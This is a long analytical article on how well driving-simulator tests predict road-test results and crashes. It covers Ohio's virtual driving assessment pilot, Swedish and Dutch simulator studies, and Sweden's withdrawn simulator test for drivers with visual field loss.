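- running into the back of a stopped vehicle;
- turning left into the path of cross traffic;
- turning left across oncoming traffic;
- leaving the right-hand edge of the road on a bend;
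- leaving the right-hand edge of a straight road.

In the rear-end and left-turn crashes, the young drivers had mostly failed to notice something, followed too closely or driven too fast for the conditions. The team first built a 35-minute laboratory drive with 22 variations on common teenage crashes. McDonald, Kandadai and colleagues tested it on 21 newly licensed teenagers and 17 experienced adults in *Simulated Driving Assessment (SDA) for teen drivers* (2015). Diagnostic Driving, a company founded by members of the team, then turned it into a shorter commercial product for cheap hardware, and Ohio's examiners added their own tasks.

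The software assigned each applicant one of ten routes at random, so nobody could prepare by watching the person before. Every route contained variations of the common crash scenarios. Random assignment is fair only if the routes are equally hard, and the British trials had shown that supposedly equivalent versions of a test can produce different results. Grethlein, Winston and colleagues (2020) had too few records to build a separate scoring model for each route, and in *Simulator Pre-Screening of Underprepared Drivers Prior to Licensing On-Road Examination* they recommended doing so with a larger sample.

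Crash records are a good basis for deciding what a test should contain, but using them doesn't establish whether someone who turns left safely on the monitor will do so in a car.

### A pilot in which nobody saw the score

The pilot started in July 2017 at one busy office in Columbus and grew to five offices. In the first 14 months, about 20,000 applicants took the virtual test just before their first attempt at the road test. Neither they nor their examiners saw the results, and everyone went on to the road test regardless of how they had done. When the state began emailing feedback to applicants in October 2018, the system held the messages until 6 p.m.

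As in Manitoba's pilot, withholding the results kept them from influencing the examiner's marking. Knowing the results could also affect how the applicant drives. A poor result might make her nervous enough to fail the road test too, which would make the simulator look more accurate than it is. Useful feedback might make it look less accurate. For example, an applicant who is told that she follows too closely might leave a bigger gap half an hour later and pass.

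Giving every applicant the road test was just as important. If Ohio had sent home those who failed the simulator, it could never have found out how many of them would have passed on the road, and any authority that turns people away from the start will have the same problem.

Ohio examiners scored road tests on paper, and copying the score sheets into a database by hand was expensive, so the researchers linked only the first 4,643 virtual tests to road results. Of these applicants, 3,397 passed the road test and 1,246 failed. The researchers then used machine learning and advice from driving experts to build a scoring algorithm that predicted from the simulated drive who would fail the road test.

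### What the score says about 1,000 applicants

Winston and colleagues report that the algorithm correctly predicted the road test result for 80% of applicants, and that 90% of those who failed the virtual test also failed the road test. These percentages are easier to judge as counts of people.

Of 1,000 applicants, about 270 fail the road test. About 100 fail the simulator test, of whom about 90 also fail the road test and 10 pass it. Of the 900 who pass the simulator test, about 180 fail the road test.

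The 90% is the test's positive predictive value, the share of people it flagged who went on to fail the road test. Its sensitivity, the share of people who failed the road test whom it had flagged, was 90 out of 270, or about a third. One in five of the people it passed failed on the road. The designers deliberately set the threshold to flag only the worst drives, because Ohio did not want to hold back applicants who were ready. A stricter threshold would have caught more of the 270 but also failed more people who could drive.

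Accuracy is a poor summary when one outcome is much more common than the other. The simulator's predictions are right about 80% of the time, but predicting that every applicant will pass would be right 73% of the time, because 73% do pass. Per 1,000 applicants, the simulator correctly predicts 90 failures that this simple rule would miss, and wrongly predicts that 10 applicants who pass will fail.

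These round numbers make the test look slightly better than it is. They imply that people who failed the simulator were 4.5 times as likely to fail the road test as people who passed it, but the published figure is 4.17, so the true sensitivity is probably a little below a third.

Such screening could still be worthwhile. Winston and colleagues projected that statewide use would prevent more than 40,000 road tests of unprepared applicants a year and save examiners about 25,000 hours. By the same arithmetic, it would delay up to 4,900 people a year who would have passed. The project set out to protect examiners, but they would still ride with two-thirds of the applicants who would fail, so that benefit would be modest.

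### Whether the accuracy holds for new applicants

Winston and colleagues don't say whether the 80% comes from records that the algorithm had not already used. This matters because an algorithm fitted to 4,643 records will usually predict those records better than new ones, since some of the patterns it has picked up are accidents of the sample (overfitting). The standard remedy is to build the algorithm on some records and test it on others. Winston and colleagues say only that they followed "standard best-practices for algorithm development and validation". The summary of a later *Health Affairs* article by Walshe, Romer and colleagues, *A novel health-transportation partnership paves the road for young driver safety*, says only that the system "accurately predicted" who would fail.

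Grethlein and colleagues did test their models on records not used to build them. From the same 4,643 applicants, they removed those who had not finished or whose recordings were missing. This left 4,308, of whom 25.4% failed the road test. They divided the records into ten parts, built each model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. One set of models used 67 measures of driving, such as average speed in school zones. The other grouped drivers by how they steered and braked at each crosswalk, junction or other point of interest on the route.

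| Per 1,000 applicants | Winston and colleagues' algorithm | Grethlein and colleagues, 67 measures | Grethlein and colleagues, grouped behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the road test | 270 | 254 | 254 |
| Fail the simulator | 100 | 66 | 35 |
| Fail both | 90 | 40 | 25 |
| Fail the simulator but pass on the road | 10 | 26 | 10 |
| Pass the simulator but fail on the road | 180 | 214 | 229 |
| Correct predictions | 80% | 76.1% | 76.2% |
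| Correct if everyone is predicted to pass | 73% | 74.6% | 74.6% |

The two models in the table caught 16% and 10% of the road-test failures, and beat the clerk by about one and a half percentage points. Two more models, which used a different machine-learning method, caught about 8%. These results may slightly overstate the models' performance, because the researchers reported the settings that gave the highest accuracy.

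The gap between the first column and the others has several possible causes. The 80% algorithm may have used better measures, since Grethlein and colleagues admit that most of theirs described the whole drive rather than particular moments. Leaving out people who did not finish also removed some predictable failures. Overfitting may explain part of the gap too. Ohio could easily have checked this, since by September 2019 it had results from about 40,000 virtual tests. It could have frozen the algorithm and compared its predictions with a few thousand later score sheets.

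### What the algorithm was picking up

Driving dangerously slowly in the simulator was the error that best predicted failing the road test. Of the people who failed, 38% had done it, compared with 6% of those who passed. Weaving and failing to give way were the next best predictors. Hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian was the weakest predictor among the listed errors, since 40% of those who failed the road test had done it and so had 32% of those who passed.

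Nearly a third of the applicants who passed the road test had just had a collision in the virtual test. They may have been poor at avoiding crashes, which the road test didn't reveal because emergencies seldom arise in it. Or they may have been unused to the pedals, or surprised by a car that braked harder than cars usually do. The link with slow driving is also ambiguous, since a person may go slowly because she drives poorly or because she has trouble using the simulator.

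Some of the virtual test's ability to predict road-test failure had little to do with driving. Of the people who failed on the road, 11% had also failed the check on following instructions, compared with 2% of those who passed. Staff told Grethlein and colleagues that some applicants gave up because of a language barrier or because they did not understand what to do, problems that would also hamper them with an examiner. A screening test can legitimately use anything that predicts failure, but sending an applicant home to practise her driving would not help her much if she needed instructions in another language.

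About 6% of applicants did not finish the virtual test, and roughly half of those applicants passed the road test. Some had not finished only because their examiner called them early. An authority that counted every unfinished test as a failure would turn away many capable drivers.

### Crashes in the first year

The road test was a convenient measure for the pilot, but the state's larger aim was to reduce crashes. The Ohio project followed thousands of people from a simulated drive into their first year with a licence, which is rare.

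In *Novel use of a virtual driving assessment to classify driver skill*, Walshe, Elliott and colleagues analysed 33,249 virtual tests and divided the drivers into four classes by their behaviour on screen, without using the road test results. The best class was careful and skilled, the second had minor trouble controlling the car, the third had more trouble and took more risks, and the fourth was the most reckless. *Driving Skills at Licensure and Time to First Crash* (2023) then matched 16,914 drivers under 25 with police crash records. All of them had taken the virtual test and passed the road test on the same day.

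| Group | Crash risk compared with average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best class | 10% lower | 6% to 13% lower |
| Most reckless class | 11% higher | 1% to 22% higher |
| Licensed at 18 | 16% higher | 6% to 27% higher |

The differences between classes remained after the analysts allowed for age, sex and neighbourhood wealth. They are better evidence of predictive validity than most driving tests can offer, but they are small. If 50 in every 1,000 average drivers crashed during the year, about 45 per 1,000 would crash in the best class and about 55 per 1,000 in the most reckless. Refusing licences to the whole reckless class would turn away about 945 people who would not have crashed for every 55 who would. The interval for that class's increase in risk also starts at only 1%.

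The analysis could not separate skill from mileage. A young man who drives recklessly in a simulator may also drive more, or more often at night, and the study recommends that future work look at exposure.

Age at licensing predicted crashes at least as well as the simulator did. At the time of these studies, Ohio required applicants under 18 to have 24 hours of theory lessons, eight hours with an instructor and 50 hours of practice with a parent or guardian. Applicants aged 18 or over could take the test without any of this training. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) examined 136,643 Ohio applicants aged 16 to 24. At 18, 37% failed the first road test, compared with 22% at 16, and people licensed at 16 had 14% fewer crashes over the first year than people licensed at 18. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's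 *Predicting Crash Risk In Young Drivers*, the 16% excess in crashes among 18-year-olds appeared within the class that had only minor trouble on the simulator. The virtual test had rated these drivers as ordinary beginners and did not detect whatever made them crash more often.

These findings do not validate the pilot's pass mark, because the crash study sorted drivers into four classes, whereas the pilot used a pass or fail result designed to match the examiner's verdict. Failing the simulator in the pilot was evidence that an applicant would probably fail the road test that day. A pass was only weak evidence that they would pass it, since 80% of those who passed the simulator also passed on the road, compared with 73% of all applicants. Neither result was validated as a predictor of whether someone would drive safely alone.

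### Who stood to gain

Flaura Winston, who led the pilot study, was also a founder of Diagnostic Driving, which supplied the software, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Virtual Driving Assessment Shows Feasibility as Part of Licensing Process*. Several of the people who analysed the results therefore belonged to a team with a commercial interest in them, and Grethlein and colleagues list the company first among their affiliations. However, public money paid for the research, the state collected the data, and blinding kept anyone from influencing the examiners.

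Blinding does not cover later choices, such as which algorithm to present and which figures to put in the summary. The pilot's summary gives the 80% and the 90% but omits the sensitivity and the 73% that a guess would achieve, though a reader can work out both from the numbers inside. The same document recommends extending the product to driving schools, vehicle fleets, older drivers and people with medical conditions. Dismissing the findings on these grounds would be unfair, especially as Grethlein and colleagues published much less flattering ones. But a licensing authority should have someone without shares in the supplier repeat the analysis before it turns anyone away from the road test.

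### What Ohio did with the test

In November 2019 Governor Mike DeWine announced a statewide programme called "Ohio – Ready, Test, Drive!", with 400 machines for the state's 57 examination stations and many of its driving schools. The local news site Richland Source reported that all new drivers would be asked to take the virtual test just before the road test, and would get feedback afterwards, whether or not they passed. The virtual test would not replace the road test. Winston and colleagues had also recommended using it to stop unprepared applicants from taking the road test, but listed that idea as still under exploration, with legislators yet to be consulted.

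There is no public evidence that Ohio ever took that step. Later accounts, including Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *New Resource Alert*, describe the results as a source of research data and ideas for better training. It is unclear whether the examination stations still used the machines in 2025 or 2026. The hospital's *Virtual Driving Assessment* dates the pilot to 2017–2019 and reports that the hospital has since moved the test into its own primary care practices. Teenagers take it there around a check-up and get advice on what to practise.

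Ohio's programme thus changed from screening to feedback, which needs less proof because a wrong score leads only to some misdirected practice. Whether feedback prevents crashes is a separate question. During the pilot, nearly 40% of applicants gave an email address to receive it, and about 30% of those opened the message within a week, or about one in eight of all applicants.

In 2020, when the pandemic disrupted road tests, the researchers suggested that the virtual test could replace the road test in such emergencies. Based on the pilot's figures, 900 of every 1,000 applicants would then get a licence, including 180 whom an examiner would have failed. A threshold chosen to avoid delaying good drivers is too lenient when no road test follows.

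### A Swedish test that disagreed with the examiners

The Swedish researchers Thorslund and Selander (2023), in *Simulator som komplement till förarprovet* ("Simulator as a complement to the driving test"), designed a simulated drive to find learners who were ready for the road test but not yet aware enough of risk to drive alone. Their aim was almost the opposite of Ohio's, since they were not trying to predict the road test result. A panel from the transport authorities and driving schools helped choose events that rarely come up in a road test, and set the criteria for failing each one.

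The simulator stood in a driving school in Linköping and had a car seat, three screens and automatic transmission. Seventy learners drove it for about 30 minutes, a few days before their road test. They faced 16 events, including an icy bend, an elk running onto the road and a girl dashing out from a stopped bus. Failing one event meant failing the whole test. As in Ohio, neither the learners nor the examiners found out the results.

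| | Passed the road test | Failed the road test |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the simulator | 12 | 14 |
| Failed the simulator | 29 | 15 |

On the road test, 34% of the 44 learners who had failed the simulator failed, compared with 54% of the 26 who had passed it. If anything, learners who failed the simulator did better on the road test, but with 70 people a difference of this size could easily be chance. The two learners who failed the most simulator events, four and five, both passed the road test.

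Thorslund and Selander conclude that a simulator could detect drivers who are not ready to drive alone. That follows only if the simulator was right about the 29 people whom the examiners passed, and the study has no crash records or other later evidence that it was. At least one event in the simulator test was faulty. Learners on a country road with a lorry close behind were meant to pull into a lay-by before turning left, and 42 of the 70 did not. The researchers found that the simulator gave drivers too little warning to do so, and they dropped the event. If a licensing authority had already been using the test, it would have failed 60% of candidates because of this design fault.

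The failure rate also varied widely among the remaining events. At least five had no failures. At the bus stop, 27 learners failed because they either hit the girl or passed the back of the bus at more than 40 km/h. When joining a motorway, 30% of the women and 4% of the men failed, most often for going too slowly. Of the 44 learners who failed overall, 32 had failed only one event in half an hour of driving.

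The learners' self-assessments partly support the researchers' concern. They generally rated their driving as average or better, even in the events that most of them failed, and several saw little risk in situations where they had directly endangered someone. That might be a reason to review the recording with an instructor. Thorslund, Thellman and colleagues (2024), in *Simulator-based driving test prescreening as a complement to driving testing*, again propose using the simulator alongside the road test, and VTI, the Swedish transport research institute, has a follow-on project to develop the screening test.

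### Dutch learners, six months apart

*Relationships between driving simulator performance and driving test results* (de Winter, de Groot and colleagues, 2009) compared data from the first simulator lessons of 804 learners in the Netherlands with the results of their road tests, taken an average of six months later. Learners who made fewer steering errors were more likely to pass first time, but the correlation between predicted and actual results was only 0.18. If half of all learners pass first time, that correlation means about 57% of the half with better predicted results would pass, compared with about 43% of the other half.

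The simulator was better at predicting how much on-road training a learner would need. Learners who worked faster, committed fewer violations and made fewer steering errors needed less training, with a correlation of 0.45. This is probably because weak learners take more lessons until their instructors think they are ready, which removes much of the early difference by the day of the test. A low correlation between early simulator scores and test results may therefore mean that the lessons worked. Ohio's applicants had no time for lessons between the simulator and the road test, which is one reason to expect a same-day simulator to predict the road result better than an early one.

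### When the simulator and the examiner disagree

When a simulator and a road test disagree, the road test may be the one in error. Examiners and traffic conditions vary, as de Winter and Kuipers (2017) note in *Relationships between years of licensure and driving style*, and the National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* describes current American licensing exams as weak predictors of driving safety.

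Inconsistent marking probably explains some of the disagreements between the simulator and the road test in Ohio, where applicants failed the road test with 26 or more penalty points. In one of Grethlein and colleagues' models, 37% of the people who failed the simulator but passed on the road had 20 to 25 points, so one more mistake might have failed them. But only 30% of all the applicants that model misjudged scored near the pass mark, so a slightly stricter or more lenient examiner would not have changed the result for the other 70%.

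Many disagreements must arise because the two tests examine different things. Ohio's road test includes a vehicle inspection and a manoeuvrability test, and an applicant can fail these without showing any weakness in traffic. The simulator tests reactions to emergencies. It may also reveal how people like to drive, not only how well they can. De Winter and Kuipers gave a short simulator test to 650 licensed drivers at a motor show, using a machine from the company where Kuipers worked. Drivers who had held a licence for longer drove more slowly and took fewer risks, and the researchers interpret the score as a measure of driving style, not skill. A reckless driver with good control of the car can pass a road test by driving carefully for half an hour beside an examiner.

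The Ohio classes fit this explanation. Applicants in the most reckless class were 19% more likely than average to fail the road test, but those in the class below them were 34% more likely to fail. In effect, examiners were somewhat more lenient towards the group that drove worst on screen. All the drivers in the crash study had passed the road test, yet the reckless class still crashed more than average, so the simulator had detected some risk that the road test missed.

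This also exposes a weakness in how Ohio set its pass mark. An algorithm trained to predict examiners' verdicts gives weight to what examiners notice. If they rarely see how drivers react to sudden hazards, those reactions will count for little in the score, however much they matter after licensing. Training on road-test results makes sense if the aim is to save examiners' time. To reduce crashes, an authority should train its algorithm on crash records instead, even though the score will then agree with examiners less often.

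To find out which test is right about a particular group, researchers would have to follow the people on whom the tests disagree. Ohio has too few drivers who failed the virtual test and passed on the road. At fewer than 10 per 1,000, even 40,000 tests would produce at most 400 of them, and if 5% crashed in a year, there would be at most about 20 crashes to analyse. The Swedish test produces a much larger share of such cases, 29 out of 70 learners. A trial that gave it to several thousand Swedish learners, kept the scores secret and checked crash records a few years later could show whether failing to slow down for a simulated girl predicts crashes on real roads.

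## Sweden's simulator test for drivers with visual field loss

VTI had earlier built a simulator test in Linköping for drivers with gaps in their vision. Passing it could help them regain a licence that the state had taken away, whereas nobody was going to use the results of the learners who met a simulated elk. From autumn 2016, Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish Transport Agency, gave a pass heavy weight when deciding whether these drivers were medically fit to drive. In April 2020 the agency announced that a pass would no longer carry any real weight, and published its reasons.

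### Drivers the law kept off the road

The visual field is the area a person can see without moving the eyes. Glaucoma, a stroke or diabetic eye damage can leave gaps in it that glasses do not correct. For an ordinary car licence, EU law requires a field at least 120 degrees wide, with no gaps within 20 degrees of the centre. Sweden withdraws the licence of anyone who falls below its own version of this standard. About 1,000 people a year have lost their licences this way, according to *Trafiksäkerhet*, a January 2026 report by the Swedish parliament's transport committee (Trafikutskottet).

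Some of these people could probably drive safely. Drivers with field loss do worse on average, but they vary widely, and some compensate by moving their eyes and head more. A man who sees nothing on his left after a stroke can learn to glance left every few seconds, which a map of his visual field won't show. EU law therefore allows exceptions. A medical examination has to rule out any other visual impairment, and the driver should also pass a practical test that a competent authority organises.

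Sweden had no legal way to hold that test on the road. Under its Driving Licence Act, a person needs a permit to practise driving or take a driving test, and the agency cannot issue one to anyone below the medical standard. A driver could apply for an exemption but could not take a road test to support the application.

Transportstyrelsen's *Utvärdering av VTI:s simulator för att testa kompensationsförmåga vid synfältsdefekter* (2020) describes how the agency tried to fill the gap. The agency was the main funder of a project in which VTI spent just over three years developing a simulated drive. It then treated that drive, which needed no permit and endangered nobody, as the practical test in the EU directive.

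In a 2016 project note, before the agency began to rely on the test, VTI warned that a pass showed only that someone could drive safely in a simulator through a scenario with several critical situations. It added that a fail did not show that someone was unsafe in traffic, because many people found the simulator harder to drive than a car, and some were tense or felt sick. VTI nevertheless concluded that the method was good enough for assessing drivers with field loss, and the agency accepted this conclusion.

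### Forty minutes straight ahead

The test used an advanced moving-base simulator. After about eight minutes of practice, the applicant drove for some 40 minutes on a motorway, country roads and city streets. VTI modelled the 37 scored events on common crashes among older drivers, since many applicants were old. Hazards appeared on the left and right, high and low. VTI paid most attention to safety margins, such as the time gap to the car in front and the time remaining before a collision.

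VTI had more than 100 people with normal visual fields drive the same route to find out what margins were normal. They were aged 55 to 75 and drove between 15,000 and 25,000 kilometres a year. VTI compared each applicant with this reference group event by event. It also set some absolute requirements, such as avoiding collisions and keeping to the speed limit.

Two assessors then decided independently whether the applicant had passed. One was a VTI researcher and the other a driving examiner from Trafikverket, the Swedish Transport Administration, which runs the country's driving tests. If they disagreed, VTI supplied a third assessor. This was rarely needed, according to *Self-Perception and the Relation to Actual Driving Abilities* (2022), a VTI-led study.

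While developing the scenario, VTI removed right-angle turns because they made many drivers feel sick. The final version had no roundabouts either, and applicants drove straight on at every junction. Leaving out the turns let more people finish, which mattered because applicants had no other practical test to take.

Everyone drove the same scenario. The test was available only in Linköping and cost about 18,000 kronor (€1,900). The 2022 study covered 723 people who had lost their licences because of field loss, of whom 264 took the test. Those who declined mostly cited the cost. Those who took it reported better health, better vision and a greater need for a licence than those who did not, so they were not typical of drivers with field loss.

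### The pause and the withdrawal

Between autumn 2016 and June 2018, the agency decided 220 exemption cases in which the applicant had passed the simulator test. It then advised VTI to pause the testing. Some people with very large gaps in their vision had passed, and the agency was unsure whether the simulator could distinguish drivers who compensated for their vision loss from those who did not. Repeat tests would also require more scenarios, which were very expensive to develop.

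The passes by people with large gaps in their visual field are weaker evidence against the test than they seem. People were tested individually on the premise that a map of someone's visual field is a poor guide to how they drive. If that is true, some people with large gaps should pass a valid test. A useless test would also pass some of them, so the agency needed evidence about how these people drove in traffic to judge whether the test worked. It had almost none.

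Some evidence suggested that eyesight affected the test results. T. Bro's 2019 study of the results, which the agency cites, found that people with central field loss failed more often than people with peripheral loss. Younger people also did much better than older ones. But Bro concluded that the available data could not show whether the simulator was sensitive enough to identify the drivers who compensated for their field loss.

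The agency reached the same conclusion in April 2020. Applicants could still submit simulator results, and the agency would read them, but a pass would no longer count as it had before. The agency had no power to close the simulator, which belonged to VTI. Earlier applicants do not seem to have lost their licences because of the decision, since about 200 people who had taken the test held renewed licences in December 2021.

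### The agency's reasons, link by link

The agency organized its criticisms by the links in Kane's chain, and had two about the first link, scoring. To keep the test secure, VTI had not published its criteria and pass mark in detail, which made them hard to judge. More seriously, no examiner had given the reference drivers an overall pass or fail, because of a shortage of examiners, according to the 2022 study. Some reference drivers had collided with something or failed to give way, so normal sight did not guarantee a pass. But nobody knew how many of them would have failed, so it was unclear whether an applicant's fail reflected poor vision or a hard test.

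All 37 events in the test also took place while the applicant was driving straight ahead, as VTI had removed left turns with crossing traffic to spare people nausea. About 18% of Sweden's fatal crashes in 2018 happened at junctions, and studies have found that older drivers have more than their share of crashes at junctions, when turning and when changing lanes. When researchers asked driver rehabilitation specialists what a simulated drive should include, they put turning left with crossing traffic first. A driver turning left has to watch traffic from several directions at once, so a gap in the visual field is especially dangerous there, and the turn is one of the manoeuvres most likely to reveal unsafe driving caused by field loss.

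All applicants drove the same scenario, which treated them alike but meant that nobody could usefully take the test twice, because they would know what was coming. VTI therefore had no sound way to check whether the same person would get the same result on another day. Being unable to retest people was a particular problem for those whose sight was getting worse. Just over 30% of those tested had glaucoma, which progresses. Someone who passed in 2016 might have lost much more of their visual field by 2019, and the simulator could no longer show whether they still compensated for it.

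The agency also worried that details would leak. Applicants might tell friends about an event, and someone willing to pay 18,000 kronor for the test might also pay for tips. A driver who knows that a pedestrian steps out after the second bus stop does not need to see him early. The agency offered no evidence that this had happened, though it could have checked whether the pass rate rose between 2016 and 2018. Random routes like Ohio's would have made tips less useful, but each new scenario in VTI's test would have needed its own reference drives.

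The graphics may also have given hints. The computers could not animate people who played no part in the critical events, so everyone waiting at a bus stop stood still. An applicant who noticed this could watch for anything that moved, which would not help much on a real street.

The most damaging criticism was that nobody had compared the reference group's simulated driving with their driving in traffic. The agency relied on a 2010 review by Owsley and McGwin, who advised against drawing conclusions about road driving from a simulator without extensive validation and follow-up studies on the road. The law kept people with field loss off the road, but the reference drivers all had licences, so VTI could have sent them out with an examiner. That would not have shown how well the test worked for people with field loss, but it would have shown whether doing well in the simulator was related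 to driving well on the road for drivers of that age.

VTI also had no direct evidence that the people who passed were compensating for their visual field loss. Eye tracking might have shown them searching the areas they could not see, but glasses can interfere with the cameras, and VTI did not study this. Someone might instead have passed because few of the 37 events fell in the part of the visual field they had lost.

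### One crash

In making the final decision, the agency acknowledged that people who lose their licences can lose contact with friends and find everyday errands difficult, but it gave more weight to the risk of deaths and injuries in traffic. Crash records could have shown how large that risk was. VTI was searching STRADA, the national database of crash reports from the police and emergency hospitals, for everyone who had regained a licence, but in 2020 there were too few drivers, and too few years of driving, to draw a conclusion.

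One of the drivers was in the database because of a collision between a car and a cyclist. The driver had a progressive eye disease and had taken the simulator test more than two years earlier. Nobody had investigated whether the disease played a part, but the agency said the crash could not be ignored and cited it as a reason for caution. That gives a lot of weight to one crash, especially in an evaluation that accepts that its numbers are too small. If the driver's sight had got worse since the test, the crash is mainly a reason to retest such people.

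The later figures have the same weakness. By December 2021, after a median of 4.6 years, one of the roughly 200 relicensed drivers had been in a crash, which the 2022 study describes as minor. Suppose that ordinary drivers of the same age had 2 recorded crashes per 1,000 people a year (an invented figure). Two hundred equally safe drivers would then have about two crashes in 4.6 years, and 200 drivers who were twice as dangerous would have about four. But the more dangerous group would still have one crash or none about 12% of the time by chance. The record therefore makes it unlikely that the relicensed drivers were many times more dangerous than others, but it cannot rule out a doubling of the risk.

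### Who passes when a licence is at stake

In June 2020 parliament asked the government to deal with the problem, and in 2021 the government assigned VTI to study how Sweden could test these drivers. In October 2022 *Regeringsuppdrag synfält* ("Government assignment on visual fields"), by Andersson, Andersson and colleagues, reported two studies relevant to the agency's criticisms.

One of them supplied the missing pass rate for people with normal sight. Of the drivers with field loss, 69% had passed the simulator test, whereas only 50% of normally sighted drivers of the same age would have. The difference was statistically significant and the opposite of what one would expect from a test of whether people can cope with poor vision.

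Andersson and colleagues attribute it to the stakes. The drivers with field loss knew that the result could decide whether they got their licences back, and they had paid heavily for the attempt. The normally sighted drivers would keep their licences regardless of the result. This explanation is plausible, but neither group drove under both conditions, so the study cannot separate the effect of the stakes from other differences. The applicants had chosen to pay for the test, and they were healthier and saw better than those who stayed away. Some may also have heard what was in the scenario. A better experiment would offer half of a group of normally sighted drivers a large reward for passing and the other half nothing, then compare their pass rates.

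Andersson and colleagues also reasonably take the 50% as a sign that the test was not too easy. But a test that half of all ordinary drivers of that age would fail is hard for reasons unrelated to field loss. Some of the 31% of applicants who failed might have failed even with perfect vision, and they stayed without a licence while normally sighted people who drove no better kept theirs.

If the stakes do explain the gap, the result depended heavily on effort. That is a further problem for the test, because the agency needed to know how people usually drive, not just how they can drive under pressure. In 2020 the agency had noted that nerves could spoil an applicant's drive, but that he might also pull himself together and drive in a way that was not typical of him. Effort may matter more for drivers with field loss than for others, because scanning the missing area can take deliberate attention.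 A driver might manage it for 40 minutes with his licence at stake, but do it less carefully on the way to the shops a year later.

### Back on the road with an examiner

The other study tested relicensed drivers in real traffic, which was legal because they held valid licences again. Trafikverket's examiners, at offices across the country, gave an ordinary driving test to 72 drivers with field loss who had received an exemption after the simulator test. They also tested 70 normally sighted drivers who matched them in age, sex, driving experience and where they lived, and another 70 who had got their licences fairly recently. About 68% of the drivers with field loss passed, compared with about 66% of the matched drivers. None of the differences between the three groups was statistically significant.

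This was much better evidence than anything the agency had in 2020. It shows that most of these drivers could pass the test that Sweden sets for new drivers, even though they had lost their licences because of their field maps. Andersson and colleagues conclude that the legal framework is unfair because it denies such people the chance to show what they can do. The result supports that conclusion, but it is much weaker as a validation of the simulator.

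One reason is that the groups were small. With about 70 people in each, the 95% confidence interval on the difference between 68% and 66% is roughly plus or minus 15 percentage points, so the drivers with field loss might really be about 13 points worse than their peers, or 18 points better. Andersson and colleagues write that an equal share of each group passed, but they showed only that they could not detect a difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, they would have needed about 370 people in each group, which is more than the total number of drivers who had regained a licence after the simulator test.

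A larger sample would not have solved the other problem: only people who had passed the simulator test took the road test. Those who failed still had no licence, so they could not legally drive. If 30% of them would have passed the road test, the simulator test was good at picking out the better drivers, but if 68% would have passed, it was no better than choosing people at random. The study's results would be the same in either case. Ohio's pilot did not have this problem because every applicant took the road test.

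The 72 volunteers were also only about a third of the relicensed drivers, and drivers whose sight had got worse may have been less willing to drive with an examiner. The volunteers had been driving again for some time, which may have improved their scanning. About a third of the experienced, normally sighted drivers failed the road test, so it is an imperfect measure of whether someone should keep a licence.

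VTI had an interest in the outcome because it had developed the test, charged for it and was now defending it. The 2022 report's first author, Jan Andersson, had also co-written the 2016 project note. Trafikverket's examiners conducted the road tests, which reduced the room for bias in the marking, but VTI still designed the study and interpreted the results.

Andersson and colleagues acknowledged in their report that nobody had yet established how the results of a simulator test and a road test differ for these drivers. They proposed a study in which people with and without field loss would take both tests, with specially trained assessors and video recordings of the road drives. The study would need an exemption from the Driving Licence Act, because the participants with field loss would have to drive in traffic before anyone knew whether they were safe. Driving instructors already accept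 a similar risk with every new learner.

### The proposal for a test in real traffic

In October 2023 the government instead ordered the agency to study whether a driving test in real traffic could help decide exemptions (Regeringen, *Uppdrag att utreda förutsättningarna för körprov i trafik vid bedömning av undantag*, 2023). The order did not cover simulators, so the agency did not have to compare the two methods.

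Meanwhile, the agency relaxed the medical standard. Since 1 February 2025, Sweden has accepted some loss of light sensitivity in the visual field, with limits similar to those in Norway and Britain. In *Svar på fråga* ("Answer to a question"), the infrastructure minister, Carlson (2024), told parliament that the agency was already applying the new limits to exemption cases in November 2024. The agency expects quite a few of the roughly 1,000 people who lost their licences each year to meet the new standard. People who still don't meet it have no practical test to take, and the agency decides their exemptions almost entirely on medical documents.

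In June 2025, Transportstyrelsen's *Körprov i trafik för bedömning av undantag vid synfältsbortfall* (2025) proposed a special road assessment, to be run by Trafikverket. It would have the same components as the assessment in the Netherlands, which has tested drivers with field loss on the road for many years. The examiners would have long experience and special training. Applicants would pay about 2,000 kronor, a ninth of the price of the simulator test. Transportstyrelsen would be able to allow people without a permit to practise and take the assessment, which would close the legal gap that had led Sweden to the simulator. The planned starting date was 1 March 2027.

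The road assessment includes turns, roundabouts and moving pedestrians, which the simulator lacked. Because no two drives are the same, people with progressive diseases can retake it as their sight changes. But the agency admits that no scientific studies show how to test drivers with field loss on the road or which manoeuvres to include. Examiners also cannot stage a hazard on the driver's blind side during a road test. Some researchers whom the agency cited in 2020 thought the simulator should be used for this, with a road drive as the last step before a decision.

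The government sent the proposal out for comment on 2 October 2025. Landsbygds- och infrastrukturdepartementet's *Remiss av Transporstyrelsens rapport Körprov i trafik för bedömning av undantag* (2025) lists Glaukomförbundet, the glaucoma association, among the recipients. VTI and Trafikverket both backed the plan but disagreed about how much evidence supports it.

Trafikverket's *Svar på remiss gällande Transportstyrelsens rapport Körprov i trafik* (2025) states that the Dutch model has long shown good results for road safety. VTI's *Remiss av Transportstyrelsens rapport Körprov i trafik för bedömning av undantag* (2025) makes a weaker claim, that VTI had followed the Dutch work for ten years and found nothing to suggest that the method was unsuitable. Nobody in the Netherlands has checked whether drivers who pass crash more or less than others, and VTI reports that this cannot be checked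 there. Sweden can check it with STRADA, and VTI, like the agency, wants a plan for collecting and reviewing the data every year. VTI is right that the Dutch record does not yet show that passing drivers are safe, though the agency had criticized VTI's own test for much the same gap.

VTI also objected to some of the proposed rules. The agency wanted to admit only people with a visual field of at least 90 degrees, but VTI finds no support for this limit in research. A fixed limit would turn some people away on the basis of a field map, which an individual test is meant to avoid. The agency also proposed allowing a single attempt, or two in special circumstances. VTI called this unreasonable while the method was unproven and the examiners were new to it, and suggested letting people try again after lessons at a driving school. It also opposed judging drivers by how aware they are of their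 field loss. The 2022 study supports this last objection, since those who passed the simulator test and those who failed had rated their own driving about equally highly.

Rather than wait for the road assessment, the Centre Party proposed bringing back VTI's simulator as a first step for people who had lost their licences because of field loss. In January 2026 Trafikutskottet recommended that parliament reject the proposal, noting that simulator tests have shortcomings and that the agency had completed its study of a road test.

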